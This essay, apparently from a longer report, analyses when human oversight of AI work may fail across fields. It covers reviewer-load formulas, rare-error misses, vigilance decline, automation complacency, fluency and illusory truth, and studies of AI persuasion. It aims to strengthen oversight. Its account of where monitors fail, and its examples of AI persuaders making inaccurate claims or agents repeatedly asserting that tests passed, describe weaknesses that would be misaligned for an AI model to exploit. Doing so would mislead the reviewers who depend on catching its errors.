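Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, though with notable variation. One weakness on their list is unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", meaning what is given up to make a system safe, usually performance. Employers in every field could similarly be tempted to skimp on paying for hours of checking.

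### Is T the same in every field?

A published model of reviewers' workload gives a way to calculate T. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each item needs, and compares it with the hours available. Load that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes capacity that grows in a straight line, however much capacity there is at the start. If capacity stays constant, the date is simple:

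years until overrun = ln(capacity ÷ present load) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth of load)

Reviewers who could handle twice their present load would reach their limit in 2.6 years if the load grew by 30% a year, and in one year if it doubled every year. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for scientific journals, but it assumes that human capacity is fixed. Naito's version allows for steady hiring, and the load still outgrows capacity.

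After the overrun, reviewers skip some items or look at each less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that left examiners with fewer hours per application led them to search less and grant more patents, and lowered the average validity of the patents granted.

The formula gives every field the same T only if they all have the same slack and the same growth in load, and there's no reason to expect that. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patent applications, court filings and academic papers. It doesn't cover a hospital whose doctors check AI-assisted diagnoses, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses, and better tools or more staff may be enough to keep up.

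Fields also differ in how much of the checking software can do. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, assumes that software can check a share of the work at any volume, and that the remainder needs people. Writing a for the share that software can check, the proportion of work that receives a check is

a + (1 − a) × (human capacity ÷ human load)

as long as people can't keep up. In Gan's example, software checks 20% and people have half the time that they need for the rest, so 60% of the work receives a check. When the volume doubles, the figure falls to 40%. If software can check everything, it stays at 100%.

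In a second field, software checks 80% of the work. If the volume grows until people in both fields have only an eighth of the time they need, the first field checks 30% of its work and the second still checks 82.5%. The shortage of hours is equally bad in both, but it is a crisis only in the first. Gan's formula counts checks but doesn't measure their quality. Software can also miss errors, such as a formal proof of the wrong statement.

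### If knowledge makes each hour go further

Specialists don't only notice more than other people. They are also faster, so it may be better to treat knowledge as something that multiplies hours. Suppose that specialists in a field get through m times as much work per hour as non-specialists would, at the same quality, and that the load doubles every τ months. Each doubling of capacity lasts for one doubling of the load, so

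extra months before failure = τ × log₂(m)

| Specialists' advantage | Load doubles every 4 months | Load doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |

If a field's specialists work four times as fast, its oversight lasts eight months longer at the faster rate of growth and 14 months longer at the slower one. A hundredfold advantage adds only two to four years. Large differences in expertise make only a modest difference to when oversight fails because the load grows exponentially.

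Naito derives the same formula with yearly growth rates and uses it to compare remedies. Hiring, training, better tools, and AI assistance that speeds reviewers up by a fixed factor all raise the level of capacity, so they delay overrun only a little. Slowing the growth of the load works better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the remaining time. Naito therefore proposes a cap on the load that enters review, calculated from countable features such as length so that nobody has to judge the content first. In simulations, the cap delayed overrun by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The input ranges were assumed, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if the cap's effect wore off within about six years.

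### How fast does the load grow?

The four and seven months in the table are doubling times for the length of tasks that AI completes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives seven months as the earlier figure and four as the recent one. Task length is a rough proxy for the load on evaluators.

Task length does give some indication of how long each piece of work takes to check. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that checking effort grows in proportion to the size of the output, because a meaningful check has to inspect some fraction of it. Better AI lowers that fraction, but in Liang's model the effort still grows in proportion to output. The exception is work that tests or proofs can check, where human effort can stop growing. The model allows no case between these two, which Liang calls its sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

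But task length doesn't measure how many tasks there are. It also describes work that AI completes only half the time, although Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. METR adds that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire with little context could do in eight hours than to what an experienced professional could do in that time.

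Other figures in the Anthropic document show how inaccurate the proxy can be. The length of software tasks its models could complete rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, a 180-fold increase. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which is three doublings in roughly two years, or one every eight months. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Merged code rose fastest at the end of this period, so its current doubling time is probably shorter.

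The same document reports that GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, received about one billion code changes in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on pace for 14 billion a year. That is a doubling roughly every three months. Nobody knows how many of those changes a person was supposed to check.

So in software alone, a fourfold advantage in checking speed could delay the failure of oversight by 6 or 16 months, depending on which measure of the load is right.

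### When the load grows at different speeds

The model has so far assumed that the load doubles at the same speed in every field. If the speeds differ, the gaps between fields return. In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, AI's time horizon doubled about every three months in mathematics contests and about every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. On most of the software and reasoning tests, it doubled every two to six months.

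If evaluators in every field could handle 16 times their present load, or four doublings, oversight would fail after 12 months in a field where the load doubled every three months, 28 months where it doubled every seven, and 80 months where it doubled every 20. The first and last failures would be more than five years apart, even though the evaluators and their slack were identical.

The field with the most expertise may not be the last to fail. Imagine two fields that each have enough evaluator hours to check four times their present load at a non-specialist's pace. In the first, specialists check four times as fast, so they can handle 16 times the present load, but the load doubles every three months and reaches that limit in 12 months. In the second, evaluators work at the non-specialist's pace, but the load doubles only every seven months and takes 14 months to reach the limit.

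In this example, shared limits bring the failure dates only partly together. If everyone's hours fell by half, oversight would fail one doubling time earlier in each field, which is three months in the fast field and 20 months in the slow one. The gap between the two dates would narrow from 68 months to 51.

How much this matters depends on the fields. METR found doubling times of two to six months in most software and reasoning tests, so four doublings take between eight months and two years. An institution that needs three years to change its procedures would experience that as a broad wave. METR describes the individual figures as noisy, and its data stop in early 2025. It also notes that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, which are easier to train on, and mostly leave out the main skills in management and nursing, so the true range across professions is probably wider.

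### What fails, and what else could fail with it

A date of failure is a convenient simplification. The signal detection model describes more fully what happens to an evaluator. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses it to study people who work alongside an automated checker, where both supply evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is running, so an organisation that minimises its costs will invest less in skill.

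In an illustration of the model, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the weakest catches 86.8%. But staff at the organisation with the best checker get no routine practice, and when the checker first breaks down they catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest checker. Training starts immediately, and the gap falls to six percentage points within ten periods.

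Staff can also catch more errors by being more suspicious. If they reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors after the breakdown instead of 21.5%. Their sensitivity, d′, is about 0.86 in both cases, so they are no better at telling good work from bad.

Gan and Gan model one organisation. If hospitals, banks and law firms all relied on the same AI checker, a fault in it would expose them all at once, whether or not their evaluators were tired. The fields with the best automated checking could be hit hardest because their people would have practised least. A silent fault would be worse than an outage, since nobody would know to start training.

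Checks are also less useful when they share blind spots. In standard signal detection theory, two equally good judges whose errors are independent have a combined sensitivity about 1.4 times that of one judge. If they always make the same errors, the second adds nothing. This applies to an AI checker built on the same model as the system it checks, and to two human reviewers who fall for the same kind of argument.

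*The Alignment Bottleneck*, which treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity, shows how a shared limit could affect fields differently. Suppose that an AI system has to learn which of M equally likely answers a person wants, that every wrong answer counts the same, and that the person's feedback carries at most C bits of information. The error rate then can't fall below

1 − (C + 1) ÷ log₂(M)

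If the feedback carries 3 bits, the minimum error rate is zero for 16 possible answers, 50% for 256 and 75% for 65,536. The person's capacity is the same in each case, and only the number of possibilities the feedback has to distinguish changes. The formula doesn't include time, but if AI takes on more complicated work over time, the number of possibilities grows. Fields with more complicated judgements would then cross a given error rate earlier, even if their evaluators were identical.

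### What would have to be measured

None of these models has real numbers behind it, and Naito describes the constraint on load as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

The most important missing measurement is sensitivity in each field, repeated as AI systems improve. Researchers could mix planted errors with sound work and record how often evaluators reject each. They need both rates because pressure can move the criterion either way. The patent examiners became more lenient when they had less time. *Beyond Accuracy*, where the overseers were language models, proposes the opposite effect, that longer records of the work make an overseer reject more, including sound work. Gan and Gan would run the tests with and without the automated checker to show how much skill people have kept, how quickly it fades, and whether they defer to the checker when it is wrong. Training records would show how long it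 takes to replace lost skill. In their example, if 10% of skill fades each period and training takes four periods to count, an organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

The load needs measuring too, in hours rather than documents. Naito compares a ten-page patent application with three claims to a 120-page one with fifty claims and eighty cited works, each of which counts as one submission. Reviewers also spend part of their time on tasks other than judging whether the work is right, such as working out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and acting on the verdict afterwards. Naito expects neither task to take less time as AI becomes more accurate.

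Giving specialists and non-specialists the same flawed work under several time limits could show which of the three models is closest to the truth. If knowledge and general ability add up, the specialists' lead should be about the same at every time limit. If a lack of either one is enough to cause failure, both groups should do equally badly when rushed, and the specialists should pull ahead only when they have time to use their knowledge. If knowledge multiplies hours, non-specialists should match the specialists once they have m times as long, and the experiment would also measure m. The answer may differ between kinds of error. A non-specialist can find a misplaced decimal point by working slowly, but the historian could spend another month on his proof and still approve it.

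## Psychology experiments on attention, memory and time

Psychologists have measured the limits of attention and memory since the 1940s, mostly with tasks much simpler than reviewing AI output. Some of their experiments tested specialists, and these bear on whether oversight will fail in many fields at once because they show whether knowledge of a field relaxes the shared limits. Such knowledge greatly extends working memory, but it has no clear effect on the tendency to miss rare targets, and few studies have tested whether it helps during long monitoring.

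### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. In a typical experiment, a screen shows several coloured squares for a fraction of a second, goes blank, and shows them again, sometimes with one colour changed. People nearly always notice the change if there are three or four squares and do worse as the number grows. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed such experiments in 2001 and put the limit at about four chunks. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, note that this figure applies when people cannot rehearse the items, and that exceeding the limit makes thinking collapse rather than slow down.

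A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. The digits 178919141066 are twelve items to a child, but only three to a historian who sees 1789, 1914 and 1066. Some psychologists doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots, and think people can remember more items if they hold each one less precisely. On either account, an evaluator can hold only a little information in mind at once.

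The best-known evidence that knowledge extends the limits of memory comes from chess. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put far more pieces back correctly than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage if the pieces were placed at random. Masters evidently recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as a unit, rather than having better memories in general. The study had only three players. Later work confirmed the main result but found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards.

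In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended the idea to longer tasks. They proposed that experts store what they are working on in long-term memory, in an organised form, and keep only a few cues in working memory for retrieving it. This would explain why skilled readers can stop partway through a text on a familiar subject, do something else, and resume with little loss. They called this long-term working memory, and it works only for the kind of material the person has practised with.

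This suggests that the shared memory limit affects overseers of AI differently depending on how well they know the field. Before letting an agent delete a folder, for example, an overseer may have to remember that it never checked its copy of the files. An experienced system administrator would probably remember this as one worrying fact, "unverified backup", while a novice would have to remember several unrelated commands. If so, overseers will be able to track agents' actions for longer in the fields they know best.

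The chess master's memory advantage depended on pieces standing where players usually put them. If AI systems start to write programs or proofs in a style that no person uses, specialists may lose some of their advantage too, as the master did with a random board. This is speculative, since AI systems learn largely from human work and mostly follow its conventions.

### Long periods of monitoring

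In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which observers watched a pointer move around a plain white background like the hand of a clock and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, later experiments found that it can begin after as little as five minutes if the task is demanding.

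Psychologists disagree about what declines. Observers might lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell a double jump from a single one, or they might demand more evidence before reporting a double jump, or stop attending for a few seconds at a time. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found all three changes and two later studies, using the same approach, that found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. If the later studies are right, tired observers can still see the difference when they look, and a break, a rota or a better incentive may restore most of their performance.

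It is also uncertain how much vigilance declines outside the laboratory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of which took place in real work. Two of the four studied radar operators, with different results. One found a decline after 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft, but it was a brief report that did not give the number of participants. The other mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

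Evidence from radiologists is no clearer. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* cites studies in which radiologists who read mammograms in uninterrupted batches called back fewer women for further tests and found just as many cancers. It also describes fatigue as an expected effect of reading hundreds of mammograms. Studies of professionals at work can show whether their performance declines over a shift, but not whether it declines more slowly than a novice's would, so the effect of expertise on vigilance is largely untested.

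Whether the result applies to AI oversight depends on the job. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* points out that vigilance tasks are hard because they are monotonous, even if each decision is easy. Approving an agent's requests one after another is a lot like watching Mackworth's clock, but working out whether the clauses of an unfamiliar contract fit together keeps the reader busy throughout. Employers in any field could create monotonous oversight jobs or redesign them, so the vigilance decrement depends more on how people organise oversight than on the subject they work on.

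### Rare targets

Even people who are not tired and can look for as long as they like miss things because those things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays, for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

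Some of these misses may come from pressing the wrong key. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested 20 young adults, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. In one group, misses rose from 10% when half of the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. The other group could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of even the rarest tools. They had often seen the tool but answered "absent" out of habit. However, in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often when they could correct their answers.

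Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for common or rare targets and, as the title indicates, attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of the effect, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they reported one. This shift in criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Sensitivity hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero). The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones did, which often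 means that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons came with enough data to include.

Feedback made the shift larger. A searcher who learns after every picture that "nothing there" was correct gets into the habit of giving that answer. Without feedback the shift tends to be smaller, and in some tasks where people sort items into categories it reverses, so that people start to count borderline examples as clear ones become rare. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the problem for real work, where people seldom find out at once whether they were right. Evaluators of AI output usually don't find out at once either. Some of them might instead drift towards rejecting sound work for trivial faults.

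The effect is even stronger for extremely rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared. An AI system could make mistakes in 5% of its legal memos but cite an overturned case in only one of every several thousand, and a lawyer who has caught many of its other mistakes may not be in the habit of looking for that one.

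### When AI errors become rarer

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer. Naito uses this to answer the common objection that more accurate models will need less supervision, and argues that accurate output can take more work to verify. The experiments support this only in part. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, people who could not correct their answers missed 19% of targets that appeared in 10% of pictures and 31% of targets that appeared in 2%. If evaluators of AI work did the same, then in 1,000 pieces of work they would miss 19 of 100 errors at the higher error rate and about six of 20 at the lower one. They would miss a larger share of errors at the lower rate, but fewer in total unless the volume of work more than tripled.

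Volume could easily do that. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

Becoming more reluctant to report something rare is often sensible. In signal detection theory, a judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the criterion at

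c = ln(number of sound items for each flawed one) ÷ d′

where c is zero if she is equally ready to make either kind of mistake. If half of the work is flawed, the logarithm is zero and so is c. If 1% is flawed, there are 99 sound items for each flawed one, and a judge with a sensitivity of 2 should set c at 2.3. The share of flawed work that such a judge misses is:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Missed if 50% of work is flawed | Missed if 1% of work is flawed |
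|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 3 | 7% | 51% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |

The table describes an ideal judge who considers a missed error and a needless rejection equally bad. The judge in the top row misses nine in ten errors but still makes the fewest mistakes possible, because there is so much sound work she could reject by accident. If a missed error were 99 times as bad as a needless rejection, she should set c back to zero. Out of 1,000 items, she would then catch about eight of the ten flawed ones but also reject 157 sound ones, so about 19 in 20 of her rejections would be mistaken.

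People don't keep responding carefully to alarms for long when most of them are false. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. They also cite studies of hospitals where between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid and staff became slower to respond to real ones. Security analysts and nurses have very different expertise, but both groups learned to discount their alarms.

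A shift in the criterion alone does not mean oversight has failed, because approval from an evaluator who misses 30% of errors is still evidence that the work is good. But sensitivity matters more when errors are rare, as the table shows. Raising d′ from 2 to 4 prevents about 14 misses per 100 errors when half of the work is flawed, and about 70 when 1% is flawed. If specialists are better at telling good work from bad, their advantage over other evaluators should grow as AI errors become rarer, at least until the errors are too subtle for specialists as well.

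AI's errors will become rare first in the fields where AI is strongest, so the rare-target effect will not appear in every field at the same time.

### More time, more people and planted errors

Experiments on rare targets give some reason to doubt that organisations can deal with rare errors by paying for slower or repeated checks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the number of missed targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and giving feedback during the bursts but not in between. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

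Taking a majority vote of independent judges helps only if most of them would catch the error alone. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority verdict of seven students was worse than the average individual's. If three independent judges each miss 20% of errors, their majority misses about 10%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. In the other conditions of the experiment, where individual students were right more often than wrong, voting mostly reduced errors.

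The same researchers also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Some images came with feedback. The rest were the real work, and 20% of those images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of feedback images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, as did statistically correcting the combined answers.

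The result suggests that planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a test of reviewers' attention, may also change how reviewers search. Hospitals, courts and software firms could use them, but specialists would have to write errors that resemble real ones.

### What expertise does not change

Radiologists are a good test of whether expertise protects people from the rare-target effect, because they are highly trained and cancers are rare in screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists over nine months, so that about 1% of the cases the specialists saw had cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12%. All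 six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

The radiologists also raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session. These rates and the miss rates imply that c was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists needed more evidence to report a cancer in the clinic. They also imply that d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. That would be a real loss of ability in the clinic, but the calculation treats a group of radiologists as one person, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

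Evans and colleagues point out that the clinic and the experimental session differed in more than the number of cancers, although they think it unlikely that people try harder in an experiment than with real patients. An earlier laboratory study found that the rarity of disease did not significantly affect how accurately radiologists read images. The two results are compatible if rarity changes how readily radiologists report a cancer but leaves their ability to see it mostly intact.

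Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the criterion shift, and took this as a sign that the effect is robust. Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially with data from so few of the qualifying studies. But if the shifts are similar, professionals start from a higher level than novices and lose about as much, as the additive model of checking skill assumes.

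Experts can also miss things they are not looking for, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, much larger than any nodule, into one scan. Most of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that many of those who missed it had looked straight at it. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) give an everyday example of looking without seeing, in which someone carefully proofreads an email but misses a repeated word.

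The radiologists' failure to notice the gorilla is easy to over-interpret. The gorilla had nothing to do with the patient's health, so missing it did no harm, and a good radiologist's attention is supposed to settle on nodules. The experiment is most relevant to reviewers who work from a checklist. A lawyer who checks an AI-written contract for the ten faults her experience has taught her to expect may miss one that is not on her list.

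Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found it in both experts and novices, mainly when they had other tasks. Conklin and colleagues add that it is worse when a machine's reliability stays constant than when it varies. An AI system that occasionally fails in visible ways may therefore keep people more alert than one whose failures are rare and hard to notice. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people became more likely to accept a mock AI system's false alarms as the system grew more accurate. Some loss of attention is reasonable, since checking a reliable machine is often a waste of time, but it becomes a problem if the person is there only to check.

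Sorted by what expertise does to them, the limits look like this:

| Limit | Effect of expertise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Relaxes it, for familiar material in the expert's own field | Chess positions; reading on familiar subjects |
| Reluctance to report rare targets | Little or none | Radiologists; comparisons of professionals and novices |
| Blindness to the unexpected | Does not remove it | Radiologists and the gorilla |
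| Automation complacency | Does not remove it | Parasuraman and Manzey's review |
| Decline during long monitoring | Largely untested | Four studies in real work, with conflicting results on radar |
| Time needed to review long documents | Probably reduces it, but little tested | Mostly inference from memory research |

Most of the cognitive limits that persist in experts concern attention, which fails in much the same way in a radiologist and a student. This gives some support to the idea that oversight of AI would fail in many fields at once. The support is limited, because how soon these lapses matter depends on how rare errors are, how monotonous the job is and how well the evaluator can tell good work from bad, all of which vary between fields.

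### From short tasks to long documents

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that take seconds. Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent an average of less than three seconds on each picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and reviewing a forty-page contract takes hours.

Some differences make document review harder than the laboratory tasks. Participants in a search experiment know they are looking for a tool. A reviewer often doesn't know what the error will look like, and it may not be in any one place. A definition on page 4 and an obligation on page 31 can each be fine alone but make the contract unworkable together. Finding such an error takes memory and understanding as well as search. The error may also be an omission, which searching the existing text won't reveal.

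Other differences make document review easier. The pages stay in front of the reader, who can take notes, go back, look things up and change her mind before signing. That makes her more like the participants who could correct their answers than those who couldn't. She also has more to do than someone watching a clock hand, so her mind may wander less.

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who plant errors in documents and count how many the reviewers find. Several medical journals have done this with manuscripts sent for peer review, and reviewers typically missed most of the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another study, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and did about as badly with missing information as with false statements.

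The rarity of errors is a poor explanation for why the peer reviewers missed them, because each manuscript contained several serious ones. The reviewers also knew the subject, since the journals had asked them to review. They may have been short of time, stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, or not known enough to recognize some of the errors. We cannot tell from the number of missed errors whether a shared limit or a lack of knowledge was to blame.

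A proper test would take a lot of reviewer time. To measure how often reviewers miss errors that occur in 1% of documents, researchers would need 5,000 documents to have 50 errors to count. At an hour each, one reviewer would need about two and a half years of full-time work, and comparing specialists with novices at several time limits would take many times longer. Evans and colleagues faced the same problem and needed nine months to insert 100 mammograms, though a radiologist reads each one in only a minute or so.

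## Experiments on fluent and persuasive argument

The remaining shared limit is susceptibility to fluent argument. Since AI systems write fluently even about subjects they handle poorly, this limit could matter in every field at once, unless knowledge protects people. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how ease of reading affects belief. Newer experiments measure how well AI systems persuade people, and how often people believe an AI system that argues for a wrong answer.

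### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Coherent arguments are easier to process, but so are claims that are clearly printed or that the reader has seen before. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, so they treat ease as a sign of truth whatever its source.

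Trusting a statement more because it is familiar is often a sensible shortcut. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people seek out trustworthy company and reliable newspapers, so a statement they have seen or heard before is more likely to be true than a new one, other things being equal. Advertisers exploit the shortcut when they repeat a misleading claim until customers believe it.

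Most of the evidence concerns repetition. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early study in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people judged sets that mixed new statements with some they had already seen. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports it in people aged 5 to 80, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists studies that found it for rumours, fake news, product claims and health information.

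The evidence for kinds of fluency other than repetition is weaker. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that experiments varying the visual contrast of statements have had mixed results. Polish may therefore add less to an AI report's credibility than the research on repetition suggests. But AI output can also be repetitive. A long report may state its main claim in the summary, the body and the conclusion, and a coding agent may say after every step that all tests passed.

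Repetition makes people more likely to believe both true and false statements. In signal detection terms, it shifts the criterion and need not reduce sensitivity. AI writing could do more damage because it weakens a link between style and knowledge that readers have learned to rely on. A person who writes clearly about contract law usually knows some contract law. Suppose an evaluator judges legal memos by two independent signs of quality, whether the law seems right to her and how well the memo reads, and each alone would give her a sensitivity of 1. If she weighs them equally, her sensitivity is about 1.4. If AI then starts writing the memos and their style no longer indicates whether the law is right, weighing both signs equally lowers her sensitivity to about 0.7, below the 1 she would get by ignoring style.

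A specialist whose knowledge alone gives her a sensitivity of 3 drops from about 3.2 to 2.8 if she gives style only the weight it used to deserve. She loses about a tenth of her sensitivity, while the novice loses half of hers by doing the same. This assumes that specialists rely on their knowledge as much as they should, and the experiments gave conflicting results on whether they do.

### Does knowledge protect against fluency?

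Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested whether repetition makes people believe statements that contradict what they know. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which re-analyses one of their experiments, 39 people marked 176 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were true, and half concerned facts that most people know, such as which ocean is the largest. Participants had seen half of the statements earlier in the experiment. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes relied on fluency even when they had the knowledge to judge the statement. In a companion experiment, they tested each person's knowledge afterwards and found that repetition still increased belief among people who knew the facts.

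*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* extends the finding to a contested subject. Participants who accepted climate science also found sceptical claims more believable if they had seen them before. These findings may not apply to experts, though, since people can accept climate science without being climate scientists, and knowing the largest ocean is general knowledge.

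Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested specialists as well as novices. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the design. Participants read descriptions of psychological phenomena and rated an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind included neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. The 81 novices in the first study found explanations with neuroscience more satisfying, as did students taking a neuroscience course, but experts did not. *Idea Technology and Ideology* adds that experts rated the good explanations lower when they included neuroscience.

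The effect on non-experts has held up. *Idea Technology and Ideology* also describes experiments in which Weisberg's group had people compare a good explanation with a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. A passing reference to the brain, without any jargon, was enough to sway them. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people liked other irrelevant features too, preferring explanations that were longer, named more causes, or attached an empty label to the thing being explained. The evidence that experts resist such features is weaker than the evidence that other people like them.

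The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. Fazio's participants judged 176 unrelated sentences and had no particular reason to think hard about any of them. Weisberg's experts were judging explanations in their own subject and could see that the neuroscience added nothing to them. Knowledge seems to protect people when the task makes them use it. Repetition also has no effect on belief when people concentrate on accuracy, according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*.

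How much fluency matters in oversight may depend on whether evaluators have the time and attention to think about each item. A neuroscientist carefully reading one AI-written explanation is like Weisberg's experts. By her hundredth explanation that afternoon, she may be more like Fazio's participants. Neither experiment had people judge fluent falsehoods in their own field under time pressure, which would be a more direct test.

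### AI systems as persuaders

When an evaluator questions an AI system about its work, the system can answer objections, unlike a fluent page. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

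Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Of eight strategies the researchers told the models to use, presenting facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

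One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under the other strategies but only 62% of the time when told to use information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have been what persuaded people. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

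Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer AI systems with skilled human persuaders on ten British policy questions. These included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions, researched them in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

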